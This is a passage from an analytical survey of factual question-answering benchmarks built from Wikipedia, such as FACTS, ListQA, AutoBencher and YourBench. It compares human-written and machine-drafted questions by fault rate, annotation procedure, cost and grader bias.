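Annotators also added dates to questions whose answers could change. For example, the question of which country held the World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League begins "As of August 1, 2024". This works only if the annotator notices that a fact can change. *REALHOP* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning, reuses part of FRAMES but omits two questions with outdated values, which reduced its set to 81. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes a stricter policy, under which each of its 900 expert-curated questions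 must contain a date or refer to a fixed source, such as the 2020 census.

### What the checks on ListQA found

ListQA, released in October 2026, is the best current example of what human writing can achieve. Its 44 writers wrote 9,045 questions from 3,765 Wikipedia tables. They trained in two pilot rounds, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran discarded the questions from those rounds. A second person then checked every item, and another reviewer checked any corrections. Validators discarded 10% of the drafts, and the audit described earlier estimated that 1.7% of the remaining questions had errors.

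This rate is low largely because validators checked the drafts. In about 10,000 drafts, they flagged inaccurate data 768 times and missing list entries 532 times. If each flag concerned a different draft, 13% of the drafts had a wrong or incomplete answer. Validators also flagged vague wording 2,502 times, although not every vague question is unclear enough to count as faulty.

The vague questions weaken the argument that authors know what they meant. Knowing the intended meaning can keep an author from noticing a second one that a stranger may see immediately. Ambiguous framing also caused most of the eight faults in the final audit. The true fault rate could be somewhat higher than 1.7%, because the auditors compared each answer only with its source table and would have missed any award or film that the table omitted.

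Other human-written benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports wrong reference answers or badly written questions in fifteen benchmarks, including three that people wrote from Wikipedia: SQuAD2.0, DROP and HotpotQA. In one problem from an arithmetic benchmark, a grasshopper jumps two inches farther than itself, and the solver has to work out how far the frog jumped.

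### Whether people write better questions

Even when machine-written questions are correct, human-written ones might be harder or more worth asking. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested whether they are harder. They made machine versions of two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP requires counting and arithmetic, and CondaQA has questions about what follows from a negative statement. They first gave GPT-4 Turbo the original writers' instructions, and no more than 4 of 16 CondaQA questions met the guidelines. After they rewrote the prompts and added automatic filters, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions did.

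Most of the five models Gill and colleagues tested scored higher on the machine versions. GPT-4o scored 84.8 on the machine version of DROP and 61.7 on the human one. They conclude that challenging benchmarks still need human writers, but the DROP comparison is weak support for this. The human questions came from an unusually hard subset, and GPT-4o scored 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human-written DROP questions, almost the same as on the machine version. They also kept a machine question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which probably removed some of the harder ones. On CondaQA the gaps were smaller, and the machine version had only 59 questions.

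They also had 16 language researchers compare human and machine questions side by side. The researchers judged 65% of the machine-written CondaQA questions valid and 58% of the human ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. These differences could be chance because there were only 63 pairs of questions, but they are no evidence that people followed the guidelines better than the model did.

The case for human writers is stronger when the questions are meant to be ones that someone would want answered. For *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), 24 crowd workers wrote questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as an amateur chef or a history professor. One question asks for the three most common professions among the fathers of best-actress Oscar winners. Wolfson and colleagues then had 18 graduate students guess who had written each of 900 questions from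 nine benchmarks, and how likely the asker was to know the answer already. The students did not know which benchmark each question came from. On these measures, the MoNaCo questions scored close to those in other benchmarks of natural questions and well above those in four partly machine-generated benchmarks.

However, those four benchmarks date from 2018 to 2023 and used older methods, so they provide little evidence about current generators. The students also thought a machine had written 20% of the MoNaCo questions, although people wrote all of them.

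### What human-written questions cost

Published costs vary widely, mainly because the questions differ so much between projects. For MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues paid $0.90 for each question and $0.50 for breaking it into steps. They also paid $0.20 to $0.50 for each answer to about 90,000 intermediate questions, since each MoNaCo question draws on 43 Wikipedia pages on average. At these rates, each of the 1,315 finished questions cost about $20, of which little more than $1 was for writing it. This excludes the time the researchers spent reviewing the work.

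SealQA is a set of 254 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that each question took over an hour, including about 45 minutes for the first draft. Six researchers worked on the benchmark for eight months and kept it small because the questions took so much work. They spent much of that time making the questions harder, revising each one until several models repeatedly failed it.

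Questions on specialist subjects cost even more. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of understanding AI research papers, reports a base payment of 30 yuan (about $4) per question and a total cost of about 50,000 yuan. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), experts earned about $100 an hour for writing and checking questions for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Krishna and colleagues call human annotation expensive but don't say what FRAMES cost.

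A rough calculation shows when human writing is the cheaper option. Let $w$ be the cost of writing a question and $c$ the cost of checking one, and suppose that checkers discard a share $d_h$ of human drafts and $d_m$ of machine drafts. If the generator costs almost nothing, then the cost of each question that survives is

$$\text{human: } \frac{w+c}{1-d_h} \qquad\qquad \text{machine: } \frac{c}{1-d_m}$$

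If checkers discard 10% of human drafts, as in ListQA, and 30% of machine drafts, as in the FRAMES trial, human writing is cheaper only when $w$ is less than about $0.29c$. MoNaCo easily meets that condition, because finding the answers cost far more than writing the questions. SealQA does not, because drafting took most of the time. If checkers discarded only 8% of machine drafts, the share with faulty reasoning in HopWeaver's sample, machine drafting would be cheaper even if the writers were unpaid.

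## The view that models should draft and people should check every question

Validators had to check every ListQA question even though trained people had written them. A project that has to pay for checking anyway can save money by letting a model write the questions. The human task also becomes simpler. Someone writing a factual question has to find a suitable fact, look for other possible answers and choose words that rule them out, while an annotator judging a draft starts with a question, an answer and usually a page that supports it.

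The time this saves depends on the question. One question in FACTS, a set of tests that Google released in December 2025, is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. An annotator can start checking the answer from Wikipedia's article on the musician Tommy Morgan. Another question, which requires adding three Olympic boxers' birth years, probably takes nearly as long to check as to write.

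Machine drafting also widens the range of subjects, because people tend to write about what they know, while a generator can start from any article. But a project that checks every item can't publish questions in a language that none of its annotators read, and Smart found volunteers for only 30 of MultiWikiQA's 306 languages.

Checking every question gives annotators a chance to find each faulty one and repair or remove it. Checking a sample would take less work, but it would mainly estimate how many questions are faulty.

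Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) describes four tests, two of which rely heavily on machine drafts. FACTS Parametric tests what a model can recall without tools, using only its parameters, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned. FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine.

### FACTS Parametric, where the model drafts the answers

The questions in FACTS Parametric reflect the interests of real users, and some read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". This reduces the gap between generated questions and real ones. Cheng and colleagues collected questions on subjects that interest many people, then picked the least common topics among them so that the test would not be too easy. The model mainly drafted the answers.

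Language models first filtered the questions against a list of criteria. Each question had to ask for one fact, have one right answer, and specify the kind of answer expected. The answer had to be short but not just a yes or no. The fact had to be permanent unless the question included a date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web and gave a provisional answer to each question. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported that answer. To filter out easy questions, they had five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, try each question without search, and kept only the questions that all five failed.

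At this stage, "failed" meant that a model's answer differed from Gemini's. If Gemini was wrong, a model that gave the right answer counted as having failed, and the question stayed. Suppose Gemini answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 (5%) wrong. If the filter removes 70% of the other 9,500 because at least one of the five open-weight models answers them correctly, 2,850 questions with right answers remain. All 500 with wrong answers also remain, except any where a model repeats Gemini's mistake. About 15% of the answers sent to the annotators would then be wrong.

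Three annotators from outside companies examined each item. They saw the question, Gemini's answer and the address of a page that might support it, and they had three decisions to make:

- **Is the answer accurate?** Annotators had to use the wider web, not just the page they were given. They marked an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed.
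- **Does the item meet all the criteria?** They gave a single verdict, true or false.
- **Which Wikipedia page confirms the fact?** If they found none, the item could not enter the benchmark.

The annotator corrected a faulty item if a simple change would fix it without altering what the user wanted to know. A new annotator then approved or rejected the corrected version. Items that nobody could fix easily were discarded, leaving 2,104.

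Counting unsupported answers as inaccurate is a good rule, because an annotator who finds no support has to reject the answer. The procedure for corrections is weaker, since only one new person had to check the final wording, whereas three people examined the original. A correction may also have made the item easy, because one of the open-weight models could have given the corrected answer all along. Cheng and colleagues don't describe running the hardness filter again or explain how they settled disagreements among the three annotators.

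### FACTS Search, where programs write most of the questions

People wrote only 328 of the 1,884 questions in FACTS Search. The other 1,556 came from three automatic methods. The table gives one published example from each set, shortened.

| Set | Items | How Google made it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that no single search could answer and that Gemini 1.5 got wrong even with search. | How many solo studio albums had 2017's most-followed person on Instagram already released? (Two) |
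| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | A program replaced the name of an obscure subject with a description. | In which month of 2017 did the drug numbered DB11978 get a special European status? (October) |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several related articles. | What do three boxers' birth years add up to? (5821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | A program joined queries to Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of linked facts. | What was the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*? (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

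The Two-Hop method starts with a question and answer from the opening summary of a Wikipedia article. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a question about where John Lennon was born. The program looks up Lennon in the Knowledge Graph, finds another way to describe him, and asks instead for "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". A model then has to identify the spouse before it can answer.

The example also shows how this method can go wrong. Ono had two husbands before Lennon, so the new question has three possible answers instead of one. A summary of Lennon's life may not mention her earlier husbands, just as the passage on Super Bowl 50 did not mention Denver's earlier games. The published question about a drug avoids this problem by using a catalogue number that belongs only to the leukaemia drug glasdegib, but hardly anyone would ask the question that way.

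The Multi-Doc method takes one article, finds similar ones, and drops those that are too similar to the first or too different from it. Gemini then writes a question that needs the first article and at least one of the others. A second program, the critic, removes questions that make sense only to someone who has the articles. It also removes answers that the articles don't support. Last, the team discards any question that Gemini can answer with an ordinary web search.

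The boxing question illustrates the work this leaves for people. The British boxer, Bobby Kelsey, was born in 1938 and the Dane, Børge Krogh, in 1942, so the reference answer is right only if the Moroccan boxer was born in 1941. A checker has to confirm all three dates and make sure that no other Dane boxed at both the 1960 and 1964 Olympics.

KG Hops questions chain simple queries together. For example, "films that actor X appeared in" and "publication date of film X" can be combined into a question about when an actor's first film came out. The answers can be wrong where the database is incomplete. If the Knowledge Graph lacks a writer's first film, the program will name the second, and an annotator will notice the error only by checking a fuller list.

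### Three raters and three tests

Three raters used Google to judge every FACTS Search question, including the human-written ones. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if all three found that its answer was correct, the only correct one, and unlikely to change within five years.

Asking raters about uniqueness separately is probably safer than asking for a single verdict on all the criteria, as Parametric does, because it prompts them to look for a second answer. A rater who looks up Yoko Ono to check for one should find her other husbands. Requiring three approvals also lets one alert rater stop a faulty question, although all three can still miss the same fault.

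The price is that one mistaken rater is also enough to remove a sound question. A question has to pass nine judgments, three from each rater. If raters wrongly fail a sound question on 5% of those judgments, independently of each other, the share of sound questions that survive is

$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63$$

More than a third of the good questions would be lost. Most of these would probably be questions that are hard to verify, such as those that need several articles. A project can tolerate this waste because a model easily produces many drafts, an advantage that a team of human writers doesn't have.

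The team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, but only after the raters had finished. That order wasted some of the raters' work and probably raised the share of faulty questions.

### Published examples that stretch the criteria

Cheng and colleagues print four questions from FACTS Parametric. The question about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene is carefully specified. It asks for the temperature in degrees Celsius, and the reference answer allows any value from 203 to 206.

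"Cristian mijares record" is harder to defend. Mijares is a retired Mexican boxer, and the reference answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws is correct. But the criteria require a single fact, and this answer contains three numbers. Boxing fans would assume "record" means wins and losses, while someone else might list his world titles. The grader also has to decide whether a reply that leaves out the draws is correct.

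A boxer's record can change too, and the question doesn't give a date. Mijares is 45 and last fought in 2018, so the answer very likely won't change. But retirement alone doesn't guarantee that, because he announced his retirement once before, in September 2009, and won a fight that November.

The reference answer to "kevin abstract hometown" is Corpus Christi, Texas, where the rapper was born. Abstract moved to Georgia as a teenager and later to San Marcos, Texas. Most people would accept that answer, but a hometown can also be the place where someone grew up.

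Neither item is plainly wrong, but both show the tension between realistic questions and precise ones. People can be vague with a search engine because they get a page of results to choose from, whereas a benchmark question has one accepted answer. Annotators were allowed to correct the wording, and changing it to "Where was Kevin Abstract born?" would have removed the doubt. The printed examples show that such wording could pass three annotators, but four examples are too few to tell how common it is among the 2,104 items.

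### What the missing rejection rates conceal

Cheng and colleagues don't report how many drafts the annotators rejected or corrected, or how long the work took, so readers can't tell whether Gemini's drafts were good or the annotators corrected a poor set. They also give no residual error rate from a later audit, which leaves the description of the procedure as the only evidence of the finished items' quality. The ListQA paper reports both kinds of figures.

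The rejection rate also determines whether machine drafting saved any money. The finished items alone required at least 6,312 individual reviews for Parametric and 5,652 for Search, and every rejected draft added more. The earlier cost comparison needs only one change, because each draft now gets three checks at a cost of $c$ each. If checkers again discard 10% of human drafts, and a share $d_m$ of machine drafts, then machine drafting is cheaper when the cost of writing a question by hand is more than

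$$3c\left(\frac{0.9}{1-d_m}-1\right)$$

If 30% of machine drafts are discarded, this threshold is about $0.86c$, less than the cost of one check. Most questions probably take longer to write than that. If 60% are discarded, the threshold rises to $3.75c$, and human writing could easily be cheaper for short questions. Requiring all three raters to approve makes a high rejection rate more likely.

### Judging an answer already on the page

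Annotators in both tests saw the proposed answer while they judged it, but SimpleQA's second answerers did not. Someone who knows the answer can search for it directly, and a search for "Kevin Abstract Corpus Christi" will bring up pages that support it. Someone who had only the question might notice the other places and ask which one was meant.

The instructions reduce this risk. Parametric annotators had to look beyond the page they were given, and Search raters had to look for rival answers. But an annotator can follow both instructions without working out the answer independently. Google could have asked one of the three annotators to answer each question before seeing the proposed answer. Each item would take longer, but this would keep the main strength of the SimpleQA method without requiring anyone to write the questions.

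### Gemini as author, filter, grader and contestant

Google's own models helped to make both tests, mark the replies to them and appear in the rankings. Their roles differ between the two.

| | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the draft answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | People, Gemini, Wikipedia and the Knowledge Graph |
| Models that removed easy questions | Five open-weight models | Gemini models |
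| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank among 15 models | 2nd | 13th |

Some of Gemini's mistakes may have become reference answers, so that other Gemini models earn credit for repeating them. Vague questions could also favor Gemini models. If Gemini takes "hometown" to mean birthplace, models that interpret it differently get the question wrong, so the hardness filter keeps it. Annotators then approve the answer because a Wikipedia page supports it. Later Gemini models may well interpret the question the same way and score a point that an equally knowledgeable model from another family misses.

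Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models for the Parametric filter so that none of the commercial models in their ranking would determine which questions were kept. This removes one source of bias, but the draft answers still came from Gemini. The annotators' search of the wider web is the better safeguard, because it can expose a factual mistake whichever model made it. It helps less with a vague question, where Gemini's reading is defensible and sources support it. The team also compared grading by Gemini 2.5 Pro with grading by a panel that also included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking of models stayed the same.

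In FACTS Search, Gemini's involvement may even have hurt Google's older models. The team removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory and Multi-Doc questions that Gemini could answer with search. People writing the Hard Tail questions had to make sure that Gemini 1.5 failed them. Leaving out questions that a model can answer lowers its score, and probably lowers the scores of models trained in similar ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last with 60.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9%, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, led with 83.8%.

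Gemini 2.5 Pro does well where it drafted the answers and badly where related models removed the easy questions, as the design would lead one to expect. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model recalled facts well and used search poorly, and FACTS alone can't distinguish between the two.

Other tests suggest that Gemini's strength in recall is real. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, similar to the rise from 63.2% to 76.4% on FACTS Parametric. Google edited SimpleQA Verified, but OpenAI's writers wrote the original questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks a newer Google model first on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that Google did not write. Gemini may still have gained a few points on FACTS by drafting the answers, but its lead elsewhere makes it unlikely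 that this is the only reason it leads FACTS Parametric.

### What high scores reveal about the answers

High scores also put a rough limit on how many reference answers can be wrong. GPT-5 had no part in making FACTS Search, and its replies matched 77.7% of the reference answers. Unless GPT-5 often made the same mistakes as Google's programs, or the grader was too generous, no more than about 22% of the answers can be wrong. The limit is loose, and it doesn't cover questions with a second correct answer, because GPT-5 may have given the one that Google chose.

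By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests, with 78.9% on Parametric and 85.6% on Search (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). If 3% of the Search questions were faulty and the model was marked wrong on all of them, they would account for about a fifth of its failures. A careful human check therefore matters more on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered than on a new one, because faulty questions make up a larger share of the failures.

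Outsiders can look for those faults in only about half of the items. Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that runs the leaderboard, keeps 1,052 Parametric and 994 Search questions private so that developers can't tune their models to them. OpenAI published all of SimpleQA, which let Google DeepMind, a rival, find and remove what it calls "noisy and incorrect labels". A similar clean-up of the private half of FACTS would depend on Google and Kaggle.

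## The view that automatic generation with a checked sample is enough

Even a carefully checked benchmark starts to become less useful as soon as it comes out. FRAMES lost 5.5% of its questions within three months because facts changed. Public questions also end up in training data, and models improve until a test can no longer distinguish between them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that average scores have reached at least 99% on one widely used set of safety tests. Kaggle's private questions for FACTS are harder to train on, but the facts behind them still change and the models still improve.

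Supporters of automatic generation would replace the questions regularly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented answers, generates new Wikipedia questions for each evaluation, so developers have no fixed set to train on. But two models tested at different times get different questions, so comparing them is fair only if a model's score varies little from one set to the next.

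### What a checked sample costs

Replacing questions often is affordable only if they are cheap to produce. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,838 questions from recent Wikipedia articles for about $18, or one cent each, whereas a finished MoNaCo question cost about $20.

Human checks would cost far more than generation. Suppose a check takes five minutes and annotators earn $20 an hour. Having two people check each of the 1,838 questions would cost about $6,100, but having them check a random 200 would cost only about $670. The saving grows with the size of the benchmark, because a random sample of 200 gives about as precise an estimate for 200,000 questions as for 2,000.

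Checking only a sample leaves nearly all the faults in the benchmark. Their effect on scores determines whether this matters. Suppose 5% of the items are faulty and the grader marks every model wrong on all of them. A model that would otherwise score 80% gets 76%, and one that would score 70% gets 66.5%, so the better model still leads. This reasoning fails if the faults lower some models' scores more than others, or if the models are only a point or two apart.

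### How AutoBencher searches for hard topics

Much of this work builds on *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), which describes a program that looks for subjects on which models do badly. GPT-4 Turbo writes the questions from Wikipedia articles that the tested models do not see. When Li and colleagues removed the articles, the economics questions became so easy that the best models answered all of them correctly.

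For each subject, such as history, the program works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics.
2. The program drops any topic whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 page views.
3. It fetches articles on each remaining topic, and GPT-4 Turbo writes 50 questions with answers.
4. A less capable model tries to answer them without the articles.
5. GPT-4 Turbo sees how that model scored on each topic and proposes five more topics that should be harder.

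After eight rounds, the program tests 17 models on every remaining topic and gives each topic a combined score. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a larger set of 300 to 500 questions on the topic with the best score.

The combined score has three parts. Let $v_c$ be the list of the models' accuracies on topic $c$. **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model:

$$\text{Difficulty} = 1 - \max(v_c)$$

**Separation** is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all the models:

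$$\text{Separation} = \text{mean}\big(|v_c - \text{mean}(v_c)|\big)$$

**Novelty** measures how far the models' order differs from the order that older benchmarks would predict. The program fits a linear regression to the models' scores on those benchmarks, which gives a list of predicted accuracies $\hat v_c$, and compares the two orders:

$$\text{Novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(\hat v_c, v_c)$$

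A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The program picks the topic with the highest value of

$$\text{Novelty} + \text{Difficulty} + 10 \times \text{Separation}$$

Separation is multiplied by 10 because its values are small. Suppose three models score 50%, 40% and 30% on a topic, giving a difficulty of 0.5 and a separation of 0.067. The total is about 1.2 if older benchmarks predict the same order (novelty 0) and about 3.2 if they predict the reverse order (novelty 2). The search therefore strongly favours topics on which models rank differently than older benchmarks predict.

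A run costs about $15, most of it for writing questions. Li and colleagues put the cost of marking the 17 models' answers at another $45. The questions are hard. In history, the best model scored 53%, compared with 93% on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions.

### Upsets that depended on who wrote the questions

The most striking changes in rank involved Google's Gemini Pro. It ranked 6th of the 17 models on older economics questions but 15th on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. It also fell from 6th to 16th in history, where the chosen topic was secret societies, and from 7th to 14th in science, where the topic was the Permian extinction.

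Li and colleagues then gave crowd workers the same topics and access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write about 50 questions on each. On these questions, Gemini Pro again ranked 15th on Fordism, but it ranked 8th in history and 5th in science, close to its usual rankings. Its weakness on Fordism seems real, while its unusual rankings in history and science were probably due largely to the machine-written questions.

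Li and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that the topics themselves reveal new patterns, because the human-written sets were also more novel on average than older benchmarks. In history, however, novelty fell from 0.39 to 0.17 when people wrote the questions. Chance may explain part of the drop, since 50 questions give only a rough ranking. But a search that favours unexpected rankings will also tend to select topics on which the generator writes odd questions, much as a hardness filter keeps faulty items.

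### What the crowd workers judged

To estimate the error rate, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo pick the paragraph of the Wikipedia article that answered each question. Crowd workers then judged whether the reference answer to the question was correct according to that paragraph. If they said the paragraph did not contain the answer, a second round of workers judged the item using the whole article.

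The workers found errors in 6.7% of the history questions and 7.2% of the science questions, although a table in the appendix swaps these two figures. The error rate was about 3% in economics and 5% overall. The overall figure includes mathematics questions, which doctoral students checked and which did not come from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues do not state the sample size, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

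The procedure checks whether the article supports the answer, not whether the question is clear or another answer would be just as good. An answer that repeats a mistake in Wikipedia passes. GPT-4 Turbo also chose the evidence for its own questions, so a worker in the first round would not see a sentence elsewhere in the article that contradicted the answer.

Li and colleagues print four of their Wikipedia-based questions, which they drew at random. The table shortens some of the wording.

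| Question | Reference answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| What major advantage did Fordism bring to industrial production? | The factory needed less manpower. | Lower prices and faster production were major advantages too. |
| What was a byproduct of Ford's large wage increases? | Workers could afford to become customers. | Fewer workers quit, which was also a byproduct. |
| What was the fate of ammonoids during the Permian–Triassic extinction? | They suffered a selective extinction 10 million years before the main event. | The answer describes an earlier event. |
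| What is the carbon-13 to carbon-12 ratio of buried organic matter "below normal"? | 2.0 to 2.5% below normal | The question is garbled, and the answer is a difference, not a ratio. |

All four items are arguably faulty, yet all four could pass the crowd workers' check because the article could support their answers. If the true fault rate were 5%, the chance of drawing four faulty items out of four would be about 1 in 160,000. Even if a lenient reader objected to only two of them, the chance of drawing at least two would be just 1.4%. The examples cover only two topics, and Fordism lends itself to vague questions about causes and effects, so the rate elsewhere may be lower. But the share of AutoBencher items that are faulty in the full sense is clearly not 5%.

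Li and colleagues call human checks "necessary for creating trust-worthy benchmarks", and they don't claim that a limited check is enough. They want automatic benchmarks to complement human-written ones, not replace them.

### YourBench and its automatic filters

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns any collection of documents into a benchmark. A program splits each document into passages, and a model summarises the whole document. Several models then write questions from each passage, with the summary as background. Using several models adds variety and makes the benchmark less dependent on one model's tendencies.

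Each generator must also quote the words that support its answer. A program looks for the stretch of the passage that best matches each quotation and scores the match as

$$\frac{2 \times \text{matching characters}}{\text{length of quotation} + \text{length of stretch}}$$

A perfect quotation scores 1, and the program discards an item if its quotations average 0.85 or less. This removes invented evidence but lets small changes through. For example, a 50-character quotation with one wrong digit in a year scores 0.98.

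Another filter groups questions with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group. That question's weight in the final score is proportional to the size of its group. This weighting makes sense only if generators produce the most questions about what matters most, but the most common topics may just be the easiest to write questions about.

Twenty annotators rated 2,000 filtered questions, three to each question, and approved about 85% by majority vote. To pass, a question had to be clear, sensible and answerable from the passage alone. Unlike AutoBencher's crowd workers, these annotators judged clarity, but their criteria did not include whether the reference answer was true. The source documents were news, government and company pages from 2025, so the 85% does not describe questions from Wikipedia.

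Annotators approved 96% of the questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini but only 81% of those written by Qwen2.5 32B. However, o3-mini's questions were the least varied of any model's, and Qwen's were the most varied. Choosing a generator by approval rate alone may therefore produce a benchmark whose questions are correct but repetitive.

### How well YourBench reproduced MMLU

Shashidhar and colleagues also used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to imitate seven parts of MMLU, including astronomy, nutrition and international law. Each new multiple-choice set took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. They gave the old and new questions to eight models and averaged each model's scores over the seven subjects. The models ranked in the same order on both versions.

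This result is encouraging, but it was partly luck. The eight models ranged from a weak 2023 model to a much stronger one from 2024, so most of the order was easy to reproduce. On the new questions, the models in second to fourth place averaged 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, recalculated from the subject scores. Each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so another run could easily have changed the order of these three models. On the original questions, they were almost six points apart.

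The subject scores are more worrying. Six of the eight models scored between 83% and 92% on MMLU's social science questions, and between 48.6% and 52.1% on the new ones. Shashidhar and colleagues describe the new questions as harder, but a set with many faulty questions would produce the same pattern. Without a human check of these questions, nobody can tell whether the scores fell because the questions were harder or because they were faulty.

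The format of the questions also matters. Majurski and Matuszek compared how models ranked on machine-written questions and on human-written ones from the same passages. The rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 for open-ended ones, the format SimpleQA and FACTS use. For open-ended questions, the correlation also depended heavily on which model wrote them. It was 0.85 with Gemma 3 27B but 0.43 with GPT-4.1, which is generally the stronger model. MMLU's multiple-choice format therefore probably made YourBench look better than it would on a typical Wikipedia knowledge test.

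### FactQA, a benchmark that renews itself

FactQA is a set of short factual questions used by aiXamine, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's platform for testing models. The institute regenerates the questions periodically, and each evaluation uses the latest version. A program fetches random Wikipedia pages on 24 broad topics, and a model writes questions that the pages answer. Automatic filters check that each answer follows from its passage and fits its question. Other models then try the questions, and the program selects a final set that is difficult, varied and unlike existing public benchmarks.

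The selection also favours questions that separate models. If a share $p$ of the models answers a question correctly, Deniz and colleagues score its separation as $p(1-p)$. A question that every model fails scores 0, which works against questions with plainly wrong reference answers. But if a question has two right answers, half the models may give one and half the other. The question then scores 0.25, the highest possible value, so this part of the selection favours ambiguous questions.

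The platform's description of FactQA mentions no human check. Deniz and colleagues had two people check 200 of their safety prompts and 200 harmless prompts that models may wrongly refuse. For the factual questions, they rely on Wikipedia and the automatic filters to establish that the answers are right.

They do measure stability, by running the process three times and comparing the rankings. The stability score for the factual questions is 0.87, meaning that two runs with different questions put about 87% of model pairs in the same order and reverse about one pair in eight. Even high stability would not prove that the questions are sound, because the same generator may make the same kinds of mistakes in every run.

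The unknown fault rate matters more because the scores are high, as they are on FACTS Search. Of the 14 models that Deniz and colleagues list, 13 scored between 85.6% and 92.9%. GPT-5 scored highest and failed 7.1% of the questions, so if 5% of the questions were faulty, they could account for 70% of its failures. The models' error rate was 31.7% on numbers and statistics but less than 9% on years. Some of the errors on numbers and statistics may come from reference answers that are too exact, as in SimpleQA before Haas and colleagues added ranges.

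The scoring rule hides some of the faults, because FactQA counts "I don't know" as a success, and a model that gave that answer to everything would score 100%. A faulty question lowers a model's score when the model gives a correct answer that isn't listed, but not when it says "I don't know".

### Making a small check count

The check by Do and colleagues is a better model for this approach. Their program starts from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source and confirms that the source supports them. It breaks each sentence into linked facts and hides one name, which becomes the answer. A model then checks that the question has only one answer. Two annotators independently judged whether each of 200 random questions was specific and understandable and whether its answer was correct and unique, then discussed any disagreements.

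Of the 200 questions, 189 passed, 10 were malformed, and one had an invalid answer, for a failure rate of 5.5% (95% confidence interval: 3.1% to 9.6%). This rate is much more informative than AutoBencher's similar 5% because it includes unclear questions and those with several right answers.

Even so, these questions can go out of date unusually fast, because the program replaces some dates with phrases such as "9 months ago" to make the questions harder. Do and colleagues tell each tested model that it is September 29, 2025, the date of their Wikipedia dump. Sound questions will become faulty if someone reuses them without that instruction.

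People can also check the questions most likely to be faulty instead of a random sample. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes a review of every fact on which four leading models all failed at least one of ten questions. Reviewers removed 43 of the 237 flagged facts (18%). They then checked 50 more facts on which three of the four models had failed, and found three errors. A targeted review removes far more faults per hour than a random one, but it misses faulty items on which a model agrees with the reference answer. It also gives no direct estimate of the fault rate, so a project that wants to publish one still needs a random sample.

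*LiveNewsBench* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model writes questions from news articles about recent events listed in Wikipedia, and people verify part of the test set. This makes the checking more useful, because the verified questions also serve as a small, high-confidence benchmark. If models rank differently on the verified and unverified questions, the unverified ones need a closer look.

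These checks cover only questions the program has already written. A new version may use different articles, another language or a newer generator, any of which can change the fault rate. For example, the Icelandic audit in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* rated less than half of its MultiWikiQA sample as free of errors. A benchmark that is regenerated every month therefore needs a new checked sample every month, at a cost closer to $670 than to $18.

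## How many machine-written questions are wrong

Published fault rates for machine-written questions range from about 5% to 57%. Some of that spread comes from differences in question quality, but much of it comes from differences in what the judges counted as a fault. The closest to a controlled comparison is the Icelandic audit in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, which includes two sets of questions that language models wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia, only one of which people had corrected.

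### Two Icelandic question sets

The corrected set, IcelandicQA, has 2,000 questions about Icelandic culture and history. GPT-4 Turbo drafted 1,900 of them from Wikipedia and 100 from news stories, and a native speaker then reviewed each one (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025, *WikiQA-IS*). The uncorrected set is the Icelandic part of MultiWikiQA, which has 5,004 questions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

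Three of the auditors, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled 200 random questions from IcelandicQA and 250 from MultiWikiQA. They marked valid items "OK" and items with mistakes in spelling, grammar or vocabulary "flawed". A third label covered wrong answers and other severe defects, including obviously poor machine translation.

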